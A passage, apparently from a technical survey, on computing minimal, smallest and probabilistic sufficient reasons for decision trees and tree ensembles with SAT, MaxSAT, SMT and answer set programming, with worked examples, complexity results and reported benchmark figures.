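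| Opposite leaves are unreachable | NOT rC; NOT rD |
| Children of node 1 | NOT r1 OR rA; NOT r1 OR p1 OR r2; NOT r1 OR NOT p1 OR NOT r2 |
| Children of node 2 | NOT r2 OR r3; NOT r2 OR p2 OR rC; NOT r2 OR NOT p2 OR NOT rC |
| Children of node 3 | NOT r3 OR rB; NOT r3 OR p3 OR rD; NOT r3 OR NOT p3 OR NOT rD |
| At most one feature kept | NOT p1 OR s1; NOT p2 OR s2; NOT s1 OR s2; NOT p2 OR NOT s1; NOT p3 OR NOT s2 |

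Since r1 is true, the second clause for node 1 becomes p1 OR r2. If r2 is true, then p2 must be true because rC is false. Node 3 is then reachable too, so p3 must be true because rD is false. The tree's clauses therefore require keeping either x1 or both x2 and x3.

The counter rules out the second option because if p2 is true, so is s2, and the last clause then makes p3 false. The solver must therefore set p1 to true, which makes s1 and s2 true and p2 and p3 false. The resulting reason is {x1}. No shorter reason exists, because k = 0 would require all three features to be open, which would violate the tree's clauses.

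The difference sets express the same requirement in two clauses, (p1 OR p2) AND (p1 OR p3), without node variables, which is simpler for a shallow tree. But in a deep tree, the same feature can appear in the difference sets of hundreds of leaves, and the total length of these clauses can grow with the square of the tree's size. Node variables avoid this growth because leaves that share part of a path also share its clauses.

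### Finding the smallest k

Each call to the solver tests one value of k, so a program has to search for the smallest k that works. Binary search would start in the middle, which is k = 392 for 784 features. At that value, the counter alone has about 614,000 clauses. Arenas and colleagues found that this first call can take most of the running time, although the smallest k is usually far below half the number of features.

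The program therefore uses doubling search. It tries k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the solver finds a reason, then narrows the range between the last two values. If the smallest reason has 44 features, the largest value it tries is 64, for which the counter has about 101,000 clauses. Doubling search makes about twelve solver calls, compared with about ten for binary search, but its formulas are much smaller.

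Two simple additions should help further. The counter can leave out features that the tree never tests, because a smallest exact reason never contains them. Running the deletion algorithm also gives an upper limit for k with very little computation.

A MaxSAT solver makes the search over k unnecessary. It finds an assignment that satisfies all the hard clauses and as many of the soft clauses as possible. Conditions 1 to 3 become hard clauses, and each feature i gets the soft clause NOT p_i, so the best assignment keeps the fewest features. Arenas and colleagues tried both approaches and found repeated SAT calls faster in most cases.

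Another option is answer set programming, in which a program consists of rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them. In the encoding by Takemura and colleagues, the solver chooses which features to open, and a rule makes the walk follow both branches wherever the tree tests an open feature. A search setting makes the solver open features whenever it can. No other feature can be added to the resulting open set, so the reason is minimal, though not always a smallest one.

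### Results for exact reasons

Arenas and colleagues tested the exact encoding in 2022 with the solver CaDiCaL on an Apple M1 laptop. The task was to recognise the digit 1 in MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, which were reduced to black or white. Each result below is an average over ten images.

| Leaves | Accuracy | Features, image is a 1 | Time | Features, image is not a 1 | Time |
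|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8% | 17.0 | 1.2 s | 3.6 | 0.17 s |
| 200 | 99.1% | 19.0 | 1.0 s | 4.3 | 0.26 s |
| 300 | 99.3% | 31.2 | 1.6 s | 4.4 | 0.33 s |
| 400 | 99.3% | 32.1 | 2.4 s | 5.2 | 0.34 s |
| 500 | 99.3% | 43.6 | 2.6 s | 5.8 | 0.50 s |

The time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the smallest reason, at about 0.05 to 0.08 seconds per feature. This fits the size of the formula, which depends mainly on n × k. The experiments also produced smallest reasons for trees that recognise the digits 3 and 9 and have up to 1,652 leaves, but the times for these are not reported.

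A few pixels are enough to show that an image is not a 1, but showing that it is a 1 requires ruling out every path that leads to "not a 1". With the largest tree, this takes about 44 pixels, which is more than most people would accept as an explanation, and no method can use fewer without giving up the guarantee. A smaller tree would shorten these reasons with little loss of accuracy, since going from 100 to 500 leaves made them two and a half times as long and raised accuracy by only half a percentage point.

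Arenas and colleagues trained the trees with randomly chosen splits to save time. Such trees are probably less compact than standard ones, which could affect the lengths in both columns.

*Enhancing the Intelligibility of Boolean Decision Trees with Concise and Reliable Probabilistic Explanations* (Bounia, 2024) compares the lengths of ordinary minimal reasons and smallest reasons for trees trained on 18 datasets. On average, minimal reasons have 7.3 features and smallest reasons have 5.5. The difference is large for a fetal health dataset (17.3 against 10.8) and small for a mushroom dataset (4.7 against 4.4). The instance's path tests 6.6 features on average, fewer than the minimal reasons contain. A minimal reason computed from the whole instance can replace a few features on the path with many that are not on it, so without a solver it is better to start the deletion algorithm from the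 path.

### Counting completions inside a formula

For δ below 1, reachable opposite leaves are allowed, provided that few enough completions end there. The formula must therefore count. Arenas and colleagues require

(number of completions with the instance's class) ≥ δ × 2^(number of open features), rounded up.

A leaf's weight is the number of completions that reach it. If a kept feature contradicts the leaf's path, the weight is 0. Otherwise, the weight is 2^u, where u is the number of open features that the path does not test, since each of these can take either value. The left-hand side is the sum of the weights of all leaves with the instance's class.

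For f at (1,1,1), these leaves are A, which tests only x1, and B, which tests all three features. The table shows the sums for four sets of features, with δ = 3/4.

| Kept | Weight of A | Weight of B | Sum | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| x1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| x2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the reason keeps only x2, the open features are x1 and x3. Of these, only x3 is off the path to A, so the weight of A is 2^1 = 2. Both open features are on the path to B, so the weight of B is 2^0 = 1. The weights sum to 3, the number needed.

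The outline in the 2022 paper defines u as the number of open features on the path. That must be a slip, because with no features kept it would give 2 + 8 = 10 completions when only 8 exist. The outline also omits the case of weight 0. An implementation based on it is worth testing on a small tree like this one.

A SAT solver works only with true/false variables, so the formula represents each weight by its binary digits. A power of two has a single 1 among its digits, and a counter for each leaf determines the position of that 1. A Boolean circuit then adds the weights as one would on paper. For the set {x2}, it adds 10 and 01 to get 11.

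Each gate of the circuit becomes a new variable with a few clauses. When two digits a and b are added, for example, the carry c is 1 exactly when both are 1, which takes three clauses:

- NOT c OR a
- NOT c OR b
- c OR NOT a OR NOT b

The number needed depends only on how many features the reason keeps, so for n features it has at most n+1 values, which a program can compute in advance. The formula sets the digits of the value for the number of features kept and compares them with the sum.

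The encoding has O(n²|T| + nk) variables and clauses. For n = 25 features and a tree with |T| = 99 nodes, n²|T| is about 62,000. For the MNIST trees with 500 leaves, it is about 600 million, which makes the encoding impractical.

### The jump between exact and probabilistic reasons

Because of this size, Arenas and colleagues tested the probabilistic encoding on images of only 5 × 5 pixels, each showing a tall or wide rectangle. These are the averages for tall rectangles and a tree with 50 leaves.

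| δ | Smallest reason | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.67 features | 2.0 s |
| 0.7 | 4.33 features | 6.1 s |
| 0.8 | 5.0 features | 7.2 s |
| 0.9 | 7.0 features | 26.6 s |
| 0.95 | 7.67 features | 33.1 s |
| 1 (exact encoding) | 8.33 features | 0.044 s |

Lowering the guarantee from 100 to 95 per cent removes less than one feature on average and multiplies the time by about 750. The time also rises as δ approaches 1, although the formula does not grow.

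One likely explanation is that a single reachable leaf of the opposite class is enough to reject a candidate for an exact reason. The solver can turn this into a short clause that rules out many other candidates. Whether a candidate is a probabilistic reason depends on the sum over all leaves, so a failed candidate rules out few others. To prove that no six-feature set reaches 95 per cent, the solver may therefore have to check a large share of these sets.

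Each average covers only three images, so the difference between 7.67 and 8.33 features is two features in total. In a separate test at δ = 3/4, trees with 15 to 20 leaves took between 2.9 and 30.4 seconds. The smallest tree was the slowest, and its reason was one of the two longest. The exact figures are therefore not very informative, but a slowdown of several hundred times is too large to be due to sampling chance.

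The probabilities also have little to do with rectangles, because almost every completion that the formula counts shows no rectangle. Only 225 rectangles fit in a 5 × 5 grid, but there are about 33.5 million black-and-white images of that size.

On these trees, exhaustive search would probably have been faster than the solver. There are about 1.8 million sets of up to eight of the 25 features, and scoring each set takes one walk over 99 nodes. The whole search would therefore take about 180 million steps, or a fraction of a second.

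Arenas and colleagues called it a challenge to match the speed of the exact case, and nobody appears to have done so since. Their 2022 abstract presented SAT solvers as a practical way to tackle these problems. The abstract of the 2025 journal version no longer mentions SAT solvers and instead reports results on the limits of approximation. The 2026 algorithm by Ordyniak and colleagues for trees with few leaves of one class is a theoretical result without an implementation.

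### Solvers with arithmetic

An SMT solver extends a SAT solver with arithmetic, so it can handle the counting directly. In their 2022 study of probabilistic reasons, Izza and colleagues compute each path's number of completions as a product with one factor per feature. If the reason leaves a feature open, its factor is the number of its values that the path allows. If the reason keeps the feature, the factor is 1 when the instance's value fits the path and 0 when it doesn't. The solver looks for the largest set of open features for which the paths with the right class account for at least a fraction δ of all completions.

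This works for features with any number of values. In the paper's example, two features have four values each and the third has two. If the reason keeps only the third feature, 16 completions remain. Three paths lead to the instance's class and cover 3, 3 and 9 of them, so 15/16 of the completions are in that class. This is enough for δ = 0.93. With no features kept, the fraction is only 21/32.

Multiplying variables can be hard for a solver, so Izza and colleagues also wrote an encoding that uses only addition. It usually performed about as well but was sometimes much larger and slower, so they report results only for the encoding with multiplication. They used the solver z3 on trees with a maximum depth of 16 and up to 500 instances per dataset. The table shows average lengths for five of the seven datasets.

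| Dataset | Nodes | Exact | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 | Solver time, δ = 0.95 | Deletion, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 1,241 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.4 s | 6.3 |
| Letters | 3,261 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 18.3 s | 8.0 |
| Soybean diseases | 219 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 0.95 s | 6.4 |
| Spam | 141 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 s | 3.8 |
| Textures | 257 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.2 s | 5.4 |

Whether a lower δ is worthwhile depends on the dataset. Giving up 5 per cent of certainty halves the length of the explanation for spam but does not change it for soybean diseases. The deletion algorithm takes about a hundredth of a second, so a user can try several thresholds and compare the lengths.

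These results help explain the jump that Arenas and colleagues found. Izza and colleagues use one encoding for every δ, and with it exact reasons are not much faster to compute. On the letters data, exact reasons took 16.1 seconds on average, compared with 18.3 at δ = 0.95. For instances with more than seven features in their exact reasons, the averages were 295 seconds for exact reasons and 220 at δ = 0.95. Much of the jump therefore comes from the specialised exact encoding, which avoids counting.

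The search is easier because it considers only features on the instance's path, but this means it can miss a shorter reason that uses other features. In Bounia's example of a loan tree, an applicant has a permanent contract, is under 40, earns over 35,000 and has repaid a previous loan. The path tests the first three facts, which together are a minimal reason for granting the loan. But the contract and the repaid loan together are also sufficient.

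With the restriction, a solver is hardly necessary. A path with 12 features has only 4,096 subsets, and one with 16 has 65,536. A program can score all 4,096 on the largest tree in the table in well under a second. Solvers are more useful for long paths or when the reason may include features off the path.

### How good deletion is, and how to check it

The deletion algorithm does not guarantee a minimal result for δ below 1, but Izza and colleagues found that between 96.4 and 100 per cent of its results were minimal, depending on the dataset and threshold. Their version starts with the path and measures how much the score falls when each feature is removed on its own. It then tries to remove the features one by one, starting with the one whose removal lowered the score least.

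A single solver call can check whether a given reason is minimal. The formula requires every open feature to stay open, at least one kept feature to become open, and the score to stay at or above δ. If the formula has no solution, the reason is minimal. Otherwise, the solution is a shorter reason, and the program can repeat the check on it.

In the earlier example with δ = 5/8, where deletion stops with all three features, this check finds the empty set. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) proves that a polynomial number of solver calls is always enough to compute a minimal reason in a decision tree. The problem is much harder for classifiers in general. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* describes decision trees as drastically easier in practice because a program can compute each score quickly.

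### Greedy selection

Some users care more about an explanation's length than its exact probability, and may want the best explanation with at most seven features, for instance. Bounia's greedy algorithm starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that gives the highest score, until it has k features. A variant stops as soon as the score reaches δ. For f at (1,1,1) and δ = 3/4, the variant chooses x1, because that gives a score of 1, and stops, whereas deletion in numerical order returns {x3}.

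The experiments compare this algorithm with the SAT encoding by Arenas and colleagues, run with the solver Glucose 4 in a binary search for the highest possible δ. The search took ten solver calls per instance, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. The greedy algorithm took less than half a second on average. The table shows results for a selection of the 18 datasets, and both methods choose from the features on the path.

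| Dataset | Boolean features | Tree size | k | SAT time | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed | 15 | 21 | 4 | 0.7 s | 0.0001 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 83 | 4 | 1.2 s | 0.0005 |
| Student grades | 30 | 33 | 4 | 42 s | 0.0007 |
| Fetal health | 93 | 110 | 7 | 1,126 s | 0.12 |
| Employees | 63 | 653 | 7 | 1,315 s | 0.08 |
| Reoffending (compas) | 40 | 570 | 7 | 1,482 s | 0.006 |

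On the 15 datasets other than fetal health, employees and compas, the SAT search took at most 42 seconds on average and the two probabilities differed by less than 0.005. Bounia attributes the large differences for fetal health and employees to SAT searches that ran out of time before reaching the required precision. The table gives absolute differences, so the greedy result may have been the better one for those two datasets.

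On 14 larger datasets, the SAT encoding ran out of memory. Bounia replaced it with an exhaustive search over all seven-feature subsets of the path, which was feasible because the paths had between 8 and 23 features on average. The greedy result was within about 0.001 of the optimum on every dataset. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with the solver, because exhaustive search always finds the optimum.

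The algorithm did worse when it could choose from all the instance's features. The average difference rose to 0.05 for a dataset on cars and 0.03 for one on tumours.

The algorithm can go wrong when features matter only in combination. Suppose the class is 1 if x1 = x2 or if x3, x4 and x5 are all 1, and every feature of the instance is 1. Keeping x1 and x2 guarantees the class. But keeping x1 alone gives a probability of 9/16, while keeping x3 alone gives 5/8, so the algorithm starts with x3. It adds x4 next, which gives 3/4, and reaches 1 only after adding x5. With k = 2, it returns x3 and x4, with a probability of 3/4, although x1 and x2 would give 1.

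In *Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization* (2023), Bounia and Koriche proved a limit on how far such methods can fall short. They count the wrong completions instead of using the fraction. This count never rises when a feature is added to the reason, and each feature removes fewer wrong completions if the reason already contains others. The count and the fraction rank sets of the same size identically. Their algorithm starts with a minimal exact reason, removes the least useful feature at each step, and returns the best set with at most k features.

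The guarantee depends on how quickly the benefit of keeping a feature shrinks as more features are kept. For f with the exact reason {x2, x3}, keeping neither feature leaves three wrong completions, keeping either one leaves one, and keeping both leaves none. The first feature removes two wrong completions and the last removes one, so the curvature is c = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. With p = c/(1 − c), the error is at most (e^p − 1)/p times the smallest possible error, or about 1.7 times in this example.

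The guarantee quickly becomes useless as reasons get longer. If the function is an AND of ten features, the first feature removes 512 wrong completions and the last removes one. This gives p = 511 and a factor with more than 200 digits. The algorithm still finds the best set in this case, because all the features are interchangeable. The support for greedy methods therefore comes from the experiments, not the guarantee. Bounia and Koriche also show that choosing the best k features is NP-hard even when they must come from a given minimal exact reason.

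### Sampling

Anchor, one of the best-known explanation tools, uses random inputs to estimate the score of a set of features. Izza and colleagues ran it on the same seven trees with its default target of 95 per cent, then computed the true scores of the sets it returned.

When Anchor used the original training data, the average true scores ranged from 32 to 77 per cent. The scores weight all inputs equally but the training data don't, so Izza and colleagues repeated the test with uniformly sampled data to make the comparison fairer. The average then reached 97 per cent on a chess dataset but was below 95 per cent on the other six. For spam, Anchor's explanations had 28 features on average, scored 65 per cent and took 835 seconds. The solver's explanations at δ = 0.95 had 3.7 features and scored 96 per cent.

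Part of this gap exists because Anchor is designed to treat every classifier as a black box, so it estimates the score without using the tree's structure. A program can compute that score exactly in one traversal of the tree, so there is no reason to estimate it for a single tree when all completions count equally.

Sampling is more useful when features are correlated and a program has no formula for their distribution. The program can then score a set of features on real or realistic inputs that share the instance's values for those features. But few recorded inputs may match. If each of seven Boolean features independently matches the instance in half of the records, only about 80 of 10,000 records match on all seven, which is too few to reliably tell a score of 93 per cent from one of 95.

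## Explaining random forests and boosted trees

Most tree-based classifiers used in practice combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data and takes a majority vote. Boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their scores. These ensembles usually predict better than a single tree, but traversing the trees is no longer enough to check whether a set of features is sufficient, so the check requires a solver.

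### Why separate walks are not enough

Checking each tree of a forest separately can fail to confirm a sufficient reason. In a forest of three trees with one test each, suppose the first tree votes 1 if x1 = 1, the second if x2 = 1, and the third if x2 = 0. The last two always cancel out, so the forest's class is x1, and {x1} is a sufficient reason for the instance (1,1). Separate checks show that the second and third trees can each vote 0, but not that they can't both do so for the same input. An exact check has to consider which leaves a single input can reach together, and 100 trees with 20 leaves each have 20^100 combinations of leaves.

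Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide in general whether fixing some feature values guarantees a random forest's prediction. They start from any OR of n terms, each an AND of features or their negations. They then build a forest with one tree per term, which votes 1 when the term is true, and n−1 further trees that always vote 1. A majority of these 2n−1 trees votes 1 exactly when at least one term is true. Checking whether fixed values guarantee a prediction of 1 therefore means checking whether they make the formula true however the other features are set. This problem is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a CNF formula has no solution.

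In 2024, Ordyniak and colleagues proved the first two ensemble results in the table below, for majority votes. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), Bassan, Amir and colleagues added the rest and extended the results to weighted votes.

| Task | One tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Check a candidate | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest contrastive explanation | polynomial | NP-complete |
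| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete |

Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than any problem in NP. If so, no program can quickly translate the search for a smallest reason in a forest into a single SAT formula, although Arenas and colleagues did this for one tree. Earlier papers had also claimed this hardness result, but Bassan and colleagues found a gap in their proofs and repaired it.

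### Few trees help, but shallow trees do not

The check remains intractable even when the trees are small. The construction by Izza and Marques-Silva already produces hard instances when every term has three literals, and the tree for such a term has only three tests. Bassan and colleagues prove more generally that ensembles remain hard to explain even if every tree has constant size.

Limiting the number of trees helps, because with k trees of at most m leaves each, a program can go through all m^k combinations of leaves. It checks whether some completion reaches all the leaves in a combination and, if so, adds up their votes or scores. Three trees with 500 leaves each give 125 million combinations, which is feasible, but ten trees with only 20 leaves each give about 10^13. For a fixed number of trees, finding a minimal reason is therefore tractable, although finding a smallest one remains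 NP-hard even for one tree. By contrast, Bassan and colleagues show that an ensemble of just two linear models is already hard to explain.

The number of trees probably has to stay in the exponent. Given a graph whose vertices have k colours, it is W[1]-hard in k to decide whether the graph contains one vertex of each colour such that every two of them share an edge. A forest can encode this problem using features that specify in binary which vertex to choose for each colour. For each pair of colours, one tree reads the two choices and votes 1 if they share an edge. The forest also has trees that always vote 0, one fewer than there are pairs. It therefore gives class 1 only if all the pair trees vote 1, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for class 0 exactly when no such group of vertices exists. The number of trees depends only on k, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for checking sufficient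 reasons would also solve the graph problem.

The circuit theorem by Ordyniak and colleagues gives a fixed-parameter algorithm under the stronger restriction that all the trees together have few leaves of the rarer class. A forest of 100 trees has at least 100 such leaves unless some of its trees assign every input the same class, so neither restriction covers typical forests.

### Handing the check to a solver

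The solver's formula requires the kept features to have the instance's values and the ensemble to predict a different class from the instance's. The kept features are sufficient exactly when this formula is unsatisfiable, and any solution gives a counterexample.

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate this with a forest that predicts heart disease. Its features are blocked arteries (x1), good blood circulation (x2), chest pain (x3) and a weight over 75 (x4).

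```
Tree 1: x1 = 0: no
        x1 = 1: x3 = 0: no
                x3 = 1: yes

Tree 2: x2 = 1: no
        x2 = 0: x4 = 0: no
                x4 = 1: yes

Tree 3: x2 = 0: x3 = 0: no
                x3 = 1: yes
        x2 = 1: x1 = 0: no
                x1 = 1: yes
```

Suppose a patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 80. The instance is (1,0,1,1), and all three trees vote yes.

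The formula has a variable for each tree's vote, v1, v2 and v3, which is true for yes. Each of the ten paths becomes one clause. For example, the path to "yes" in tree 1 becomes

NOT x1 OR NOT x3 OR v1.

Three more clauses state that at least two trees vote no:

(NOT v1 OR NOT v2) AND (NOT v1 OR NOT v3) AND (NOT v2 OR NOT v3).

To check the candidate {x1, x3}, the program adds the clauses x1 and x3. Tree 1 must then vote yes, so the formula can be satisfied only if the other two trees vote no. But tree 3 votes yes whether x2 is 0 or 1, so the formula is unsatisfiable and {x1, x3} is a sufficient reason.

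### Two loops around the check

The deletion algorithm works as it does for a single tree, except that each check is now a solver call. For this patient, if it tries x1 first, it can remove it, because the other three features are sufficient together. It must then keep all three and returns {x2, x3, x4}, although {x1, x3} is shorter. When a formula is unsatisfiable, a solver can report which of the fixed values it used to derive the contradiction, and the program can drop all the others at once, which saves some of the calls.

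A different loop finds a smallest reason. It uses the same principle as the difference sets of a single tree: every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature on which a counterexample differs from the instance. The program collects these sets of differing features and repeats three steps:

1. Find a smallest set of features that hits every set collected so far.
2. Ask the solver for a counterexample to this candidate.
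3. If there is none, return the candidate. Otherwise, add the features on which the counterexample differs from the instance to the collection as a new set.

For the patient, the loop might run like this.

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Features that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0,0,0,0) | x1, x3, x4 |
| 2 | x1 | (1,0,0,1) | x3 |
| 3 | x3 | (0,1,1,1) | x1, x2 |
| 4 | x2, x3 | (0,0,1,0) | x1, x4 |
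| 5 | x1, x3 | none exists | |

The result is a smallest reason because every sufficient reason hits all the collected sets, and no set smaller than the candidate does. This method is called the implicit hitting set approach because the program never lists all the sets in advance. It needs a second solver to find the candidates, usually one for MaxSAT or integer programming. Shrinking each counterexample's set to a contrastive explanation speeds up the search. In round 1, changing x3 alone would have been enough to change the prediction, and adding {x3} immediately would have made round 2 unnecessary. The number of rounds still grows exponentially in the worst case, whereas deletion never needs more calls than there are features.

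### Encoding a full-sized forest

The pairs of trees that cannot both vote yes are easy to list when there are only three trees, but the formula for 100 trees needs a counter. Izza and Marques-Silva use cardinality networks, which sort the votes with auxiliary variables so that a single output shows whether enough of them are true.

With more than two classes, the rival class only has to get more votes than the original one. For M trees, this is the case when

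(trees that vote for the rival) + (trees that do not vote for the original class) ≥ M + 1.

The threshold is M if the rival would win a tie. The encoding uses variables to select a rival, so it needs only two counters instead of one per rival. One counter is for rivals that win ties against the original class, and the other is for rivals that lose them.

For a numeric feature, the encoding uses one variable for each interval between the forest's thresholds. Exactly one of these variables is true, which rules out impossible combinations of tests.

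Izza and Marques-Silva tested the deletion loop on 32 datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees of depth 3 to 8. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, computing a minimal reason took less than a second on average for all but three datasets. Their program was faster than the heuristic tool Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 instances, and Anchor took 14 times as long on average. An SMT encoding of the same forests was much slower than the purely propositional encoding.

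Some of the reasons are long. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the average reason kept about 35 of the 64 features, judging by the number of satisfiable calls. Computing a reason took 2.8 seconds on average, which is fast, but few people would find one that long useful.

The encoding also doesn't fit every random forest. The scikit-learn library averages the trees' probability estimates instead of counting votes, so Izza and Marques-Silva had to modify its training program. Explaining an unmodified scikit-learn forest exactly requires handling sums of fractions, as it does for boosted trees.

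### Moving the sum into the objective

In boosted trees, each leaf has a real-valued score. With several classes, each class has its own trees, and the model predicts the class with the highest total score. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three species of iris and two trees per species, trained with XGBoost. For one flower, the totals are 0.723 for setosa, −0.404 for versicolor and −0.416 for virginica.

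The flower's petal length of 1.4 is sufficient for "setosa". It fixes the totals for setosa and virginica, and versicolor's total is at most 0.361 + 0.280 = 0.641. The margin of 0.08 is small, so a solver that compares such sums cannot round them too coarsely.

An SMT solver can represent the totals directly as sums of real variables, but Ignatiev and colleagues found that these long sums slow it down. One likely reason is that the outputs of a few trees rarely determine which total is higher. The solver may have to fix the outputs of most trees before it finds a contradiction, and it then learns little that helps in the rest of the search. Translating the sums into clauses is another option, but the resulting formulas can be very large.

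The MaxSAT encoding leaves the sums out of the constraints. The hard clauses describe only the trees, the intervals of the features and the fixed values. Each leaf has a variable that is true if the input reaches it. The solver then maximises

(total of the rival class) − (total of the original class).

The candidate is sufficient if the maximum is negative for every rival class. With K classes, checking this takes up to K − 1 optimisations, one per rival.

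The scores become the weights of soft clauses. A leaf variable t with a positive score w gives the soft clause t with weight w. A negative score −w gives the soft clause NOT t with weight w, and the program subtracts w from the result, because −w·t = w·(1 − t) − w. In the comparison of virginica with setosa, two leaf variables have negative scores, with weights 0.723 and 0.416. When the petal length is 1.4, the input reaches both of these leaves and no leaf with a positive score. No soft clause is satisfied, so the maximum is 0 − 0.723 − 0.416 = −1.139, which is the difference between the two totals.

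Three further techniques make this fast enough for a deletion loop:

- **Stopping early.** The check only needs the sign of the maximum, so the solver stops as soon as its bounds show whether the maximum is negative.
- **Reusing conflicts.** The solver records which groups of soft clauses cannot all be true together. Later checks differ only in the fixed values, so many of these conflicts still apply.
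- **Grouping the weights.** The solver deals with the largest scores first and adds smaller ones in stages. Existing rules for forming these stages often failed, because almost every leaf has a different score, so Ignatiev and colleagues group weights by how close they are to each other.

The experiments used 21 datasets, with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3 or 4. No run had a time limit. The MaxSAT method took 3.2 seconds per minimal reason on average and 42 seconds at most. The SMT method averaged 16.7 seconds and took almost 25 minutes at most, and Anchor averaged 10.2 seconds. The table shows average times for five of the datasets.

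| Dataset | Features | Classes | Checks per reason | MaxSAT | SMT | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60 | 2 | 33 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 26.2 s |
| Spam | 57 | 2 | 41 | 10.1 s | 42.8 s | 6.7 s |
| Pen-written digits | 16 | 10 | 17 | 4.0 s | 29.5 s | 13.9 s |
| Vowels | 13 | 11 | 13 | 11.9 s | 60.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Textures | 40 | 11 | 37 | 24.7 s | 150.9 s | 51.5 s |

Anchor was faster on the spam dataset and about as fast on the vowel dataset, but its explanations come without a guarantee. The SMT method was also faster on some easy instances, including 42 per cent of those in a wine dataset, where both methods took about a tenth of a second.

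### Guaranteeing the confidence as well as the class

Boosted trees for two classes usually convert the total score S into a confidence, 1/(1 + e^(−S)), for the positive class. A sufficient reason guarantees only that the score stays on the same side of zero. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) measures how weak this guarantee can be by computing the least confident completion of each reason.

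They also compute reasons that keep the score above a chosen threshold. Fixing more features can never lower the worst possible score, so the deletion algorithm still returns a minimal set. At each step, the solver Z3 finds the worst score possible when a feature is no longer fixed, and the program removes that feature if the score is still above the threshold. The table shows averages over 100 instances of the positive class per dataset. In the last two columns, the score must stay above 75 per cent of the instance's own score.

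| Dataset | Confidence for the instance | Guaranteed by ordinary reason | Features | Guaranteed with threshold | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 87% | 58% | 4.9 | 84% | 6.7 |
| Mushrooms | 99% | 62% | 3.3 | 99% | 8.0 |
| Spam | 92% | 52% | 13.3 | 89% | 19.1 |
| Telescope (MAGIC) | 84% | 59% | 3.5 | 81% | 5.3 |

The ordinary reasons often cover inputs that the model classifies with very little confidence. For example, the model was 98 per cent confident about one person in the income data, but the five features in the ordinary reason guaranteed only 51 per cent confidence. A six-feature reason, which replaced age and occupation with three other features, guaranteed 89 per cent.

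Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest, but they measure it against the number of features in the dataset, which puts the increase for spam at about 10 per cent. The new reasons are 44 per cent longer than the ordinary ones for spam and more than twice as long for mushrooms. A lower threshold is a reasonable compromise. At 25 per cent of the score, the mushroom reasons have 4.7 features and guarantee 91 per cent confidence. Between 1 and 34 per cent of instances, depending on the dataset and class, had a reason of the same length with a higher guaranteed confidence.

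### Reasons that need no exact check

In *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) propose majority reasons, which are much easier to check. A majority reason is a minimal set of features that is sufficient for each of more than half of the trees. A program can check this by walking each tree separately, so the deletion algorithm takes polynomial time. Finding a smallest majority reason is still NP-hard, but it requires solving only one MaxSAT formula instead of alternating between two solvers.

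A majority reason still guarantees the forest's class, but it may contain unnecessary features. In the forest at the start of this section, whose votes are x1, x2 and NOT x2, the exact reason for (1,1) is {x1}. The third tree votes 0, so a majority reason must guarantee the votes of the other two and therefore needs both x1 and x2. An auditor could conclude from it that x2 affected the decision, although the forest's class never depends on x2.

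Tree-specific reasons apply the same idea to boosted trees. Takemura and colleagues credit them to a 2023 paper by Audemard and co-authors. For a positive decision, the program adds up the lowest score each tree can give under the fixed values. If the sum is positive, the class is guaranteed. The sum can be lower than any total the trees can actually give, because there may be no single input that gives every tree its lowest score. Suppose the first tree gives 3 when x1 = 1, the second gives 2 or −2 depending on x2, and the third gives the opposite of the second. With x1 fixed at 1, the true total is always 3, but the sum of the lowest scores is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the program also keeps x2.

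### Results with answer set programming

In January 2026, Takemura and colleagues compared their answer set programs with PyXAI, which uses SAT-based methods. They trained ensembles of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6 on 20 datasets and explained 100 instances from each. The table shows the percentage of runs that finished within 100 seconds.

| Task | PyXAI | Answer set programming |
|---|---|---|
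| One sufficient reason, forest | 100% | 57.7% |
| One majority reason, forest | 100% | 98.7% |
| All majority reasons, forest | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| One contrastive explanation, forest | 60.8% | 100% |
| All contrastive explanations, forest | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| One tree-specific reason, boosted trees | 100% | 20.8% |

The first two rows show that reasons are easier to find under the weaker definition. With answer set programming, more than 40 per cent of the searches for an exact reason ran out of time, but almost none of the searches for a majority reason did. The 100-second limit is too long to reveal a difference for PyXAI.

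Takemura and colleagues identify two bottlenecks. An answer set solver replaces the variables in the rules with all their possible values before the search starts, which can take an exponential amount of memory. The method for exact reasons also has two stages that need different solvers. Their approach has its clearest advantage in finding one contrastive explanation, where it finished every run while PyXAI failed on almost 40 per cent.

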